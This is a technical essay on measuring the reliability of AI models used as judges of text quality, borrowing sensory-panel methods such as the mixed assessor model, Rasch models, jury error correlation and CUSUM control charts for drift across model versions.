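Some panel leaders object to using the mixed assessor model to adjust for differences in scale use that they are supposed to fix. If assessor 4 uses a fifth of the range that assessor 7 uses, they argue, the assessors need reference samples, and subtracting the difference from the error term only makes a badly trained panel look better. Sipos and colleagues report that laboratories usually handle scale use through training, by giving the panel reference samples tied to fixed points on the scale. They add that removing scale differences from the error may be inappropriate when the panel is supposed to use an absolute scale, on which a 6 means a particular intensity.

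The defenders reply that training never removes the differences completely. Schlich, in *The analysis of sensory profiling data revisited by scaling*, describes the assumption that panelists use similar widths of the scale as "in practice known to be untrue", for partly psychological and partly physiological reasons. Some people avoid the ends of any scale, while others taste bitterness more keenly and have good reason to spread bitter products further apart. Peltier, Visalli and Schlich (2016), in *Multiplicative decomposition of the scaling effect in the Mixed Assessor Model*, separate these causes by splitting each assessor's slope into a general coefficient, which applies to every attribute, and a specific one for each attribute. A low general coefficient suggests a habit that practice might change, while a low specific coefficient suggests weak sensitivity to that attribute.

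Both sides are partly right, and their disagreement matters less when analysts use the model to diagnose differences in scale use as well as correct for them. The 45.3% figure is good evidence that these differences persist in working panels, so ignoring them doesn't solve the problem. But the objection holds whenever decisions depend on the uncorrected scores. If a brewery rejects any batch that scores above 6 for metallic taste, an assessor with a slope of 0.4 will let bad batches through, even if the analyst corrects for the slope afterward.

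The same applies to AI judges. A developer who only wants to rank stories can allow for a judge's slope, but one who publishes every story that scores above 8 needs a judge whose 8 matches the intended standard. Comparing a judge's slopes across attributes is still useful, even though an AI has no physiology. A judge that compresses its scores on every attribute probably avoids the ends of the scale in general, whereas one that compresses only its vividness scores may be failing to detect vividness.

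### The four judges again

This table shows the results of applying the model to the invented scores, with the average of all four judges as the panel mean. The typical residual is the root mean square of what is left in a judge's average scores after removing severity and slope.

| Judge | Severity: distance from the panel's average | Slope on the panel mean | Typical residual, in points | Correlation with the mean of the other three |
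|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 | 1.92 | 0.82 | .75 |
| B | −2.5 | 1.85 | 0.68 | .82 |
| C | +1.8 | 0.12 | 0.13 | .69 |
| D | +0.3 | 0.11 | 1.51 | −.26 |

A and B have almost the same slope, and the main difference between them is B's severity. The slopes alone don't distinguish C from D, since both are close to 0.12. C's slope is low because its scores barely vary. D's scores vary over 4.5 points, but mostly in ways unrelated to the panel's scores. The residuals do distinguish them, because C's are tiny, while D accounts for about two thirds of all the disagreement among the four judges. In the notation of the cherry study, C would get an equals sign and D a minus.

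The correlations in the last column overstate C's agreement with the other judges. C's .69 is close to A's .75, but it depends entirely on the single 8 that C gave to passage 6, which the other judges also happened to score highest on average. If C had given that 8 to passage 1 instead, the correlation would have been −.37. Correlation ignores how large the differences between a judge's scores are, so one stray score from a judge that rates nearly every passage the same can produce as high a correlation as a clear pattern from a judge that distinguishes between passages.

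The last column compares each judge with the mean of the other judges, because with four judges, a quarter of the full panel mean is the judge's own score. ISO 11132 uses the full panel mean to check an assessor, and Sipos and colleagues criticize it for this reason. Including the judge would raise A's correlation from .75 to .93, B's from .82 to .95, and D's from −.26 to .08, which would hide that D's scores tend to fall as the others' rise. D's slope is also inflated, and falls from 0.11 to −0.26 when D is left out of the mean. In a panel of 20, the effect would be much smaller.

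One outlying judge can inflate the other judges' residuals, even when each judge is compared with a panel mean that excludes its own scores. A's typical residual of 0.82, which suggests moderate disagreement, arises mostly because D gave passage 1 an 8 and raised the panel mean. With D removed from the panel, A's residual drops to 0.12. A developer who finds one judge with a very large residual should therefore recalculate the others' residuals without it before drawing conclusions about them.

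Separating scale use from disagreement changes the result for the four judges as a panel. Scale use accounts for about 52% of the interaction in their scores, and disagreement for the other 48%. Under the two-way model, F for the passages is 2.0, below the critical value of 2.9 at the 5% level. Under the mixed assessor model, F is 3.4, above the critical value of 3.1. The panel does distinguish the passages, though almost entirely because of judges A and B.

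Dividing a narrow judge's scores by its slope stretches its error along with its signal. For C, which has almost no signal, this would inflate the replicate error from 0.29 to about 2.4 points, while for A it would shrink the error from 0.58 to 0.30. Standardizing, which means dividing each judge's scores by their own standard deviation, has the same effect. It would give C as much spread as A, though all of C's spread comes from one stray 8. *Correcting for different use of the scale* (2008) compared several corrections on a panel's scores for 14 cheeses and found that simple standardization works only under quite restrictive assumptions, while the assessor model works more generally.

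### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The fullest test of these ideas on AI judges is Sunkavalli's essay-scoring audit, submitted in August 2026. Its 12 judges used six versions of Anthropic's Claude, three of Amazon's Nova, two of Meta's Llama and one of Alibaba's Qwen. These models are all older than the strongest models of late 2026.

The essays came from two public collections. Sunkavalli took 977 from the main one, which holds practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Markers score these on five competencies, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, so totals run from 0 to 1,000. Another 1,400 came from ASAP, a collection of English student essays published for a 2012 competition, in which two trained raters independently scored every essay. Each judge scored each essay three times, except that Claude Sonnet 4 did not score the English essays because the provider withdrew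 it from Sunkavalli's account before that scoring began.

Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting data for the main analysis. The study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460, so most developers could afford a full audit. The judges had to give scores without reasoning, so judges that reason first may behave differently.

The judges' correlations with the human scores ranged from .47 to .56, which gives little reason to prefer one judge to another. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, scored the essays 30 points above the human marks on average, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below. This 219-point gap amounts to 44 points per competency, more than a whole step on the rubric. Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick had the same correlation, .53, but differed by 149 points on the average essay.

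Weighted kappa did reflect some of this, at .38 for Llama 4 Maverick and .25 for Sonnet 4.6. But, as with judges A and B, we can't tell from the lower figure whether Sonnet 4.6 is too harsh or puts the essays in the wrong order.

The human scores for the Brazilian essays are a weak reference because they come from essay-correction websites that don't identify the markers. This makes the zero point for severity uncertain, and therefore whether a given judge is too harsh, but it doesn't affect the spread between judges, which stayed at 219 points when Sunkavalli measured each judge against the average of all the judges.

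### Where the variation comes from

Because every judge scored every Brazilian essay three times, Sunkavalli could divide the variance of the total scores by source:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation, in points | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays on the same topic | 56.7% | 117 | Differences the scores are meant to measure |
| Judges | 16.7% | 64 | Severity |
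| Judge by essay | 14.3% | 59 | Scale use and disagreement together |
| Replicates | 7.8% | 43 | Replicate error |
| Essay topics | 3.5% | 29 | Topics that earn higher scores overall |
| Judge by topic | 1.0% | 16 | Judges who are harsher on some topics |

Replicate error is one of the smaller sources of variation. Repeating the calls and averaging them would reduce it but would not change severity or the judge-by-essay variation. Sunkavalli found that averaging made the scores steadier but did not bring them up to human accuracy. Running the judges at a temperature of zero moved their average scores by no more than nine points, so severity is not a product of random sampling.

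The judge-by-essay share corresponds to the interaction in the two-way model. Sunkavalli did not fit a separate slope for each judge, so these figures don't show how much of the 14.3% is scale use and how much is disagreement. Sunkavalli has released the scores, and a mixed assessor model would be a sensible next analysis.

On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. This is some direct evidence that the judges used a narrower range of the scale than the human markers did, but part of the effect comes from grouping the essays by their human marks. Some essays are in the top fifth because their human marker was generous, so any other marker would tend to score them lower.

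To remove the illusion, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one trained rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The squeezing remained for all 11 judges on two of the four essay sets, was absent on another, and reversed on a set of long narratives. Where it occurs, adding a constant to a judge's scores will not fix them, because weak essays need a different correction from strong ones.

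### How trained people compare

The two trained raters on the English essays differed in severity by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, depending on the essay set. The harshest and most lenient of the 11 AI judges differed by 15% to 33% of the range. The extremes of 11 judges will nearly always be further apart than two raters, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'.

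The people had trained for the task, while the judges had only a rubric condensed from the official scoring guide. In sensory terms, the study compares a trained panel with newcomers who have read the instructions. It does not show that AI judges would remain this far apart after training. In Sunkavalli's own trial, calibrating judges on human-scored essays removed most of the offset but not the disagreement.

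A model's severity also varied with the set of essays, the wording of the rubric and the model version. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest judge on the English essays but only the fourth harshest on the Brazilian ones. Rewording the Portuguese rubric largely preserved the judges' order of severity (Kendall's tau = .89 between the two orders), but rewording the English rubric changed it more (tau = .56). A new version of a model could move the scores by as much as 133 points. A developer therefore has to measure severity for the exact prompt and kind of item in use.

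Severity may matter less when choosing between judges. Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for severity would change which judges had the highest weighted kappa, and found no changes in rank larger than chance could explain. However, the test could only have detected fairly large changes.

### Rasch and item response models

Researchers in education usually separate severity from quality with a many-facet Rasch model. The version Sunkavalli used describes the odds that judge j gives essay n a score in category k rather than the one below, on competency d and replicate r:

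log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − α_j − δ_d − ρ_r − τ_k

Here θ_n is the quality of the essay, α_j the severity of the judge, δ_d the difficulty of the competency, ρ_r the effect of the replicate, and τ_k the difficulty of reaching category k. Severity corresponds to a_i in the sensory models, but with the opposite sign and in log-odds instead of points, so the model suits scores with only a few categories and data in which each rater has seen only some of the items. But this version has no slope for each judge, so it cannot treat scale use as a separate fault. Ariakpomu (2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, applies the many-facet Rasch model to sensory ratings.

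The graded response model that Choi and colleagues fitted to seven AI judges does have a slope. The probability that a judge gives an item of quality θ a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(θ − β_k)])

In this equation, the discrimination α is how sharply the judge's scores respond to quality, and the thresholds β_k are the levels of quality at which the judge moves up to the next score. Choi and colleagues warn against comparing these values directly between judges, because a judge that never gives a 1 or a 2 has no thresholds for those scores. They compare the estimated quality of the items instead, and distinguish two ways a judge can depart from human scores. In a calibration mismatch, which is close to a difference in scale use, estimated quality rises steadily with the human score, but at different rates for different judges. They found this when judges scored the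 coherence of summaries. In a validity gap, estimated quality levels off or falls as the human score rises, as it did for the visual quality of edited images. Correlations with people on the image tasks were near zero, so these judges resembled D more than B.

### Halo

A judge that scores several attributes at once can let a general impression influence the separate scores, which is called halo. A high correlation between attributes doesn't prove halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore fitted the Rasch model first, to account for each essay's overall quality, and then correlated the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted scores) across competencies. If a judge's grammar score is higher than the model predicts whenever its argument score is too, the same impression probably influenced both.

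On the Brazilian essays, these leftover correlations averaged .26 and ranged from .15 to .49 across the judges. The human baseline, from two sets of English essays, averaged .15. By the rule Sunkavalli set in advance, the judges showed more halo than trained people, though they exceeded the threshold by only .016.

The comparison involved different essays, languages and rubrics, so Sunkavalli ran another 7,700 calls to have the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the result reversed.

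| | Median judge | Range of the judges | The two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay set 7 | .19 | .07 to .36 | .36 and .47 |
| Essay set 8 | .37 | .27 to .58 | .53 and .59 |

On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the human rater who showed more of it. Sunkavalli considers the question open, and the human figures give good reason to agree. The same raters' scores gave values between .00 and .26 when analyzed alone, but between .36 and .59 when analyzed together with the judges' scores. Because the statistic changes this much with the choice of statistical model, it cannot be used to compare studies, and may not support fine comparisons within one.

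The test of a remedy is more useful because it compares each judge with itself. Six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 Brazilian essays, with a separate call for each competency. The median leftover correlation fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. Some of the fall may come from splitting up random error, since one unusually harsh call can no longer lower all five scores together. Either way, the five scores depend less on one another, but each essay needs five calls instead of one.

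## What agreement and consistency do not prove

Judges A and B rank the six invented passages almost identically, while judge D ranks them differently. This does not show that D is wrong. A and B might both be responding to something that often accompanies vivid imagery, such as long sentences, while D responds to the imagery itself. More analysis of the same scores cannot show which judges are right, because repeatability and agreement only compare judges with themselves and with each other.

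### What stands in for truth

A lager's true bitterness can't be looked up or checked against a purchased standard, as a solution's acidity can, so sensory laboratories usually treat the trained panel's mean as the right answer. ISO's definition of severity also uses the panel mean when the true score is unknown. The mean is good for identifying an assessor who differs from the rest of the panel, but it cannot show that the whole panel is wrong. The beer panel that trained toward its own average settled well below the experts' target for malty flavor, even though none of its assessors was far from the panel's mean.

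Spiked samples give a panel leader a firmer check because the direction of the difference is known in advance. A tomato juice with added salt should score higher for saltiness, though the leader doesn't know by how many points. A brewery can also use instruments to measure the bitter hop acids in its beers and check that the panel's bitterness scores rise with them. But sweetness can mask bitterness, so two beers with the same reading may taste different. In a trial between laboratories, an organizer sends the same samples to several panels, and a panel whose scores differ from all the others has reason to look for a fault.

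Each of these checks has a possible counterpart for an AI judge:

| Sensory check | Counterpart for a judge | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trained panel's mean | Mean score of several trained human readers | Whether the readers share a mistake |
| Spiked sample | A text with its imagery deliberately removed | How many points the change is worth |
| Instrument reading | A count or measurement, such as the sharpness of an image | Whether people perceive what it measures |
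| Trial between laboratories | A second team with its own readers, rubric and judges | Which team is right if they differ |

Degraded texts are the easiest of these to obtain. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies the idea to factual accuracy by measuring how often several judges all miss the same deliberately corrupted claims. Measurements are the least useful for prose, since few literary qualities have a corresponding measurement. The last row requires more than running a second model on the same rubric, because any confusion of vividness with ornament in the rubric would affect both models' scores.

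### Consistent judges compared with people

The two small judges that nearly always repeated their scores in Tiwari's tests did not match human ratings well. Nine people rated the same 300 answers, and the judges' scores correlated with the human averages at only .28 and .34. The more repeatable judge was also less accurate, missing the human average by 28 points out of 100, compared with 19 for the other. On writing questions, neither correlation exceeded .16. The two judges' scores correlated with each other at .53, so a developer who checked only whether the judges agreed would have overestimated how well they matched human ratings.

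Both models were old, and the answers came from a small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The human ratings are also odd because the average correlation between two raters was .97, far higher than is usual when people rate quality. The study proves that a judge can be consistent and inaccurate, but its correlations are weak evidence about current judges.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran a much larger comparison, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. Developers often report raw agreement, which is the share of items on which the judge and people choose the same answer. Some of those matches are luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the actual agreement, p_o, with p_e, the agreement that luck alone would produce:

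κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than kappa for all 21 judges. The judge with the highest kappa, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of .51. The average gap was smaller on the other two benchmarks, about 24 and 10 points.

Chance agreement cannot explain the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. If two answers are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of .70. Balanced labels, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, would narrow it by lowering chance agreement. More likely, their raw figure leaves out the pairs people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, part of the gap comes from judges that pick a winner where people saw a tie. Developers should report both figures, calculated on the same items.

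Norman and colleagues also had judges compare each pair of answers in both orders, so a fair judge should favor each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B favored one position about 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 63%, yet both had test-retest reliability of at least .95. The judges ran at a temperature of zero, which makes repeated answers likely, and a bias toward one position is as repeatable as a good judgment. Repeating the comparisons in a single order therefore cannot reveal this bias. The bias is not universal, since Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of an even split.

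Good agreement on one benchmark did not guarantee good agreement on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. Some of that drop is noise, because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench are so close that small differences change the ranking.

A stricter test is whether a judge's error is smaller than the typical difference between two trained people. Sunkavalli made this comparison on the four sets of English essays, and the best judge passed on one, with an error of 2.63 points against a difference of 2.74 between the two raters. The best judge failed on the other three sets, most clearly on set 7, where its error was 3.54 points and the raters differed by 1.88. Even the one pass overstates how well the judges did, because it counts only whichever of the 11 did best on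 that set.

### Why nine judges can be worth two

Developers often use several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Suppose there are n judges, each judge's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

(σ² / n) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With independent errors, ρ is zero and nine judges reduce the variance to a ninth. With correlated errors, the average is only as good as one from a smaller number of independent judges:

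n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For nine judges with ρ = .44, this gives 9 / 4.52, or about two effective votes. A hundred such judges would give about 2.2, and adding more could never raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

In the formula, ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. Their scores should correlate anyway, because they describe the same items. A developer can't work out ρ from the judges' scores alone, because calculating errors requires a reference such as human scores. The formula also doesn't account for a mistake that is the same on every item. If all nine judges score every story a point too high, their average is also a point too high.

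*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three main datasets are parts of ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labeled every item. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset and counted the most common human label as correct. A further test on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers, produced the .44 in the example above.

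| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote of nine judges | Best single judge | Predicted if judges erred independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The nine judges together never clearly beat the best single judge, although a developer would need human labels to identify that judge. Unanimity was also weak evidence that an answer was correct. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong on about one unanimous item in 5,000.

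Some of the correlation arises because Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree about, and any judge is liable to miss the majority's answer on those. Ten human labels drawn at random for each item were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, though that is still about twice as many as the AI judges were worth. Even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. Ambiguous items therefore account for part of the shortfall but not most of it. None of these tasks is about taste, and ρ could be higher or lower on tasks that are.

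In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), AI judges predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users to see which does better. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as they agreed with the test results.

Shared errors also make significance tests overstate the evidence when each vote is treated as independent. If ten judges compare two systems on the same 100 questions, their 1,000 votes are not independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) simulated many comparisons of this size. In the worst-affected category, counting every vote separately produced a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% when each question was counted once. Combining the judges' votes on each question before running the test corrects this problem.

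### What a better jury recovers

Mixing model families does not guarantee that judges make independent errors. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

Newer models may be more alike in their mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which chose the right answer on 91% to 93% of their RewardBench pairs. The correlation between their errors was .56, so the three together were worth 1.4 independent votes. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this correlation. If 4% of the reference answers are wrong, three excellent judges will all appear to make the same mistake on that 4%, which would be about half of their recorded errors. Hossain and colleagues checked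 the effect of wrong labels, but on much weaker judges, for which a few bad labels matter less.

Combining strong and weak judges worked better than combining models from different companies. Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, the three models from different companies scored 93.3% without the small models. On a second dataset, where judges chose the safer answer, the leading models had a smaller advantage and the mixed jury was the most accurate. Judges whose errors are independent are worth adding unless they make far more errors than the others.

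Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got the same kind of gain with a small change to the jury. Their 32 judges were together worth about two votes. They started with a jury of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with models that ranked 15th or lower. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points because the removed members had mostly duplicated the others. They used the correct answers to choose the replacements, so the gain on new items would probably be smaller.

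Some evidence does favor combining judges from different companies. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, the two most accurate three-judge juries each had judges from three companies, but the test had only 243 items, so the differences could be due to chance. Varying the prompt may also help. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing model families does not make errors independent while the judges share a prompt, and *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found less bias in groups that varied the prompt and rating scale as well as the model. But on RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found that judges given different styles of prompt shared as many errors as judges given the same style.

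Robust averaging addresses a different fault, in which one judge occasionally fails badly. If three judges give a story a 6, a 7 and a 0, and the 0 is a formatting error, the mean is 4.3 but the median is 6. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, extend the median to judges that score several attributes by finding the point with the smallest total distance from all the judges' sets of scores. When they replaced 30% of these sets with random extremes, their method cut a three-judge jury's error by about 19% on one dataset, compared with the ordinary mean. When no scores were corrupted, it typically raised the error by about 1%, and at most by 6.4%. That is a small increase in exchange for the protection, but a developer who discards unreadable answers has already dealt with a common cause of such failures. And if two of the three judges make the same mistake, the median will be wrong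 too.

Another approach gives more weight to reliable judges. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use a model of paired comparisons in which the probability that judge k prefers item i to item j is

P_k(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(s_i − s_j) / σ_k])

The method estimates each item's quality, s, and each judge's noisiness, σ_k, from the comparisons alone, without human labels. With eight small judges ranking news summaries, plain averaging had a correlation of .452 with human rankings. Fitting the model with equal weights raised this to .494, and letting the weights differ raised it to .505. The best single judge reached .504 with the same kind of model, so the weighted jury's main advantage was that nobody had to know which judge was best.

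These weights give more influence to consistent judges, and Tiwari's judges were highly consistent. If most judges consistently prefer longer summaries, the method may give them more weight. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without ground truth, nobody can distinguish a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority.

Human labels help only a little once the judges' errors are correlated. Kohli tried weighting judges by their measured accuracy, along with an established method for estimating each judge's error pattern, and neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. With few labels, simple methods are safer, because seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 combinations of verdicts, most of which will have few labeled examples. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026)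 found that simple weights had a lower error than a separate estimate for every combination in 16 of 20 comparisons. A developer choosing between a ninth judge and more human-scored items should usually choose the human scores, since they show which judge is best and how far its errors overlap with the others'.

### When a minority is worth keeping

Most of this research counts any departure from the majority's answer as an error. If 60 out of 100 people choose one label and 30 choose another, a judge that agrees with the 30 is marked wrong. This is defensible when the label describes a defined attribute, but not when it describes how much people like something.

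Suppose ten readers rate how much they enjoyed a story. Seven give it an 8 and three give it a 2, so the mean is 6.2. A panel leader who trained them toward the mean could get all ten to answer 6. Their scores would then be repeatable and unanimous, but wouldn't reflect how much any of them enjoyed it. Robust averaging would give an 8 and ignore the three dissatisfied readers. Rewriting a judge's rubric until its scores match those of other judges carries the same risk.

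Li and colleagues tested whether AI judges could reproduce the spread of human opinion. For each item, they compared the share of the 32 judges that chose each label with the share of people who did. On the three ChaosNLI tasks, the judges came about as close as a random sample of two to four people would. On online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different set of 32 judges did about as well as one and a half people. For questions like these, five human readers would be more informative than 32 models.

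A dissenting human score is noise if the person does not repeat it when tasting or reading the same thing blind. If the person does repeat it, the cause may still be a misunderstanding. An assessor who gives a higher bitterness score whenever the panel leader adds acid has confused bitter with sour and needs training. But if one assessor in ten tastes metal in a beer, picks out the same beer in a blind retest, and detects a sample spiked with iron, the other nine may be less sensitive. If that assessor were trained to agree with them, the brewery would lose its best detector of metallic taste.

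When the question is what readers like, a repeatable minority view needs no outside confirmation, because it is a fact about those readers. Finding out how many other readers share it takes a larger sample. A publisher might not change anything for one reader who hates dense prose, but probably should if three in ten hate it.

An AI judge is different because developers use it to stand in for readers and are not trying to please it. Its disagreement with readers matters if it reflects something in the text or matches the view of some group of people. Judge D's odd ranking could do either, or it could be a mistake. Removing the imagery from a passage would show whether D responds to imagery at all, and comparing D with each reader separately would show whether anyone shares its ranking. The second test is impossible if the developer has kept only the readers' averages.

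## Detecting drift with fixed reference items

An AI judge that agrees with human readers in March may no longer agree with them in September. As with a sensory panel, we can detect this change only by having the judge score the same items each time.

### Why panels drift and why judges do

ISO attributes panel drift to changes in sensitivity or to new biases. These can develop within an hour, as strong flavors dull the palate and people tire, or over months. If a brewery spends a year developing very bitter beers, its assessors may start giving a 4 to a lager they used to give a 6, and they may all shift together because they have tasted the same beers. Assessors also leave, and their replacements have their own standards.

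None of this happens to a judge with fixed weights, prompt and settings. Apart from replicate error, its scores for a constant item change only when someone changes the judge, and then usually all at once. The provider may update the model or serve it differently, and the developer may edit the prompt without thinking of the result as a new judge.

Routine scores can also change because the items have changed, even when the judge has not. If a writing tool starts to produce duller stories, their average score should fall. On a chart of weekly averages, this fall looks the same as a judge drifting toward harsher scores.

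### Charting a constant product

Sensory laboratories borrowed control charts from factories to track a constant product over time. Sipos and colleagues list several, including the Shewhart chart and the CUSUM, or cumulative sum. On a Shewhart chart, the panel leader plots the reference product's score at each session and draws limits three standard errors above and below its usual value. If the panel is stable, only about one point in 370 falls outside the limits. A CUSUM adds up the departures from the usual value, so a small shift that persists eventually becomes obvious.

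The 2012 edition of ISO 11132 had a worked example of each chart in its annexes. The 2021 edition dropped these examples and the procedures for reproducibility.

*An effective way to minimize drifting and monitor the performance* is a case study of a panel that assessed the quality of herring. The assessors tasted the same reference product before every session to remind themselves of the attributes and the scale. The study found no drift in 19 months and attributes this to the reference, but it followed only one panel, so it can't show how much the assessors would have drifted without it.

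The herring panel also received the reference as an unknown sample. An open reference can help prevent drift, but the panel leader has to hide the reference to measure drift, as with any duplicate. Likewise, the anchor items that test an AI judge for drift have to stay out of its prompt.

Herring spoils, and if a fresh batch gets a different score, the fish may have changed rather than the panel. Saved texts avoid this problem because they stay the same.

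### Six weeks of anchor scores

Suppose a developer has 20 anchor items and records each one's average score over many calls as its baseline. Every week, the judge scores each item once, and the developer subtracts the item's baseline from the new score. If the judge has not changed, these differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard error of their weekly mean is 0.8 / √20, or 0.18, so the Shewhart limits, set at three standard errors, are 0.54 points above and below zero.

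For the CUSUM, the developer divides each week's mean shift by the standard error to get z_t, and calculates

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + z_t − k)

The allowance k, here 0.5, keeps ordinary scatter from building up. The chart signals when C_t passes a limit, here 5. A second sum, with the sign of z_t reversed, detects falling scores.

| Week | Mean shift, in points | Shift in standard errors | CUSUM |
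|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.28 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.68 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1.96 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.68 | 3.81 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.24 | 5.55 |

No week comes close enough to 0.54 for the Shewhart chart to signal, but the CUSUM passes its limit in week six. The CUSUM was last at zero in week two, which suggests that the judge changed shortly afterward.

These values of the allowance and limit are common choices. With them, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 465 weeks, which is no more often than the Shewhart chart. It takes about 10 weeks on average to detect a lasting shift of one standard error, compared with 44 for the Shewhart chart. For a shift of three standard errors, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster, at about two weeks. A developer should run both, since a judge's largest changes tend to be sudden.

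The baseline needs more than one call per item. With a single call, its mean would typically be off by one standard error, which is twice the allowance. That error would enter every week's difference, and the CUSUM would signal after about ten weeks even if nothing had changed.

When an AI judge runs at temperature zero, its repeated scores for a reference item barely vary. Control limits based on their spread are so narrow that a trivial change in the provider's servers can push a score outside them. For such a judge, it makes more sense to base the limits on the smallest shift that would affect a decision.

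### How many anchor items

Control charts suit routine monitoring. When the developer knows that something has changed, a single comparison of the same items before and after is enough. The number of items it takes is

n = [(z_α + z_β) · s / δ]²

Here δ is the smallest shift that matters and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting the shift, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 1.28. If s is 0.8, detecting a shift of 0.3 points takes 75 items, and detecting a shift of 0.6 points takes 19.

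Estimating s from repeated calls to one version can make it too small, because those scores show only replicate error, while a new version also moves some items more than others. In Sunkavalli's essay data, replicate error alone would give paired differences with a standard deviation of about 35 points out of 1,000. The actual standard deviations across version changes were 47 to 104 points. For the most uneven change, an anchor set sized from replicates would have needed almost nine times as many items.

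This test is also unsuitable for weekly use. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a developer who ran it every week on an unchanging judge would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

### Five version changes in essay scoring

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the 977 Brazilian essays. Four pairs were successive versions within a model family, and the fifth was two generations of Meta's Llama.

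| Change of model | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 45 points more lenient | +.025 to +.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 133 points harsher | −.128 to −.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 19 points harsher | −.021 to −.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 125 points more lenient | +.122 to +.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | 71 points harsher | −.013 to +.030 |

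All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Their direction was unpredictable even within one family, since the first Sonnet update made scores more lenient and the next made them much harsher. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally able classes, the second class would have appeared 133 points worse, or about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human marks.

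Kappa clearly moved in four of the five cases, which refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement with human marks stays the same. Weighted kappa itself reflects severity, so it rose when a new version came closer to the human marks and fell when one moved away. In the fifth case, the Llama judges went from about 30 points above the human marks to about 40 below. Because the two distances are nearly the same, kappa showed no clear change, so a developer who monitored only kappa could miss the 71-point shift.

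Monitoring the scores directly worked better. Sunkavalli repeatedly drew small sets of essays, compared their scores under both versions, and counted how often a paired test detected the shift. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point Opus shift needed about 100 essays. The sample-size formula gives a similar figure of about 110 essays for a 99% chance of detecting a 19-point shift when the standard deviation is 47 points. A monitor based on kappa detected the large Sonnet shift only 77% of the time with 20 essays, and it didn't show the shift's direction or size.

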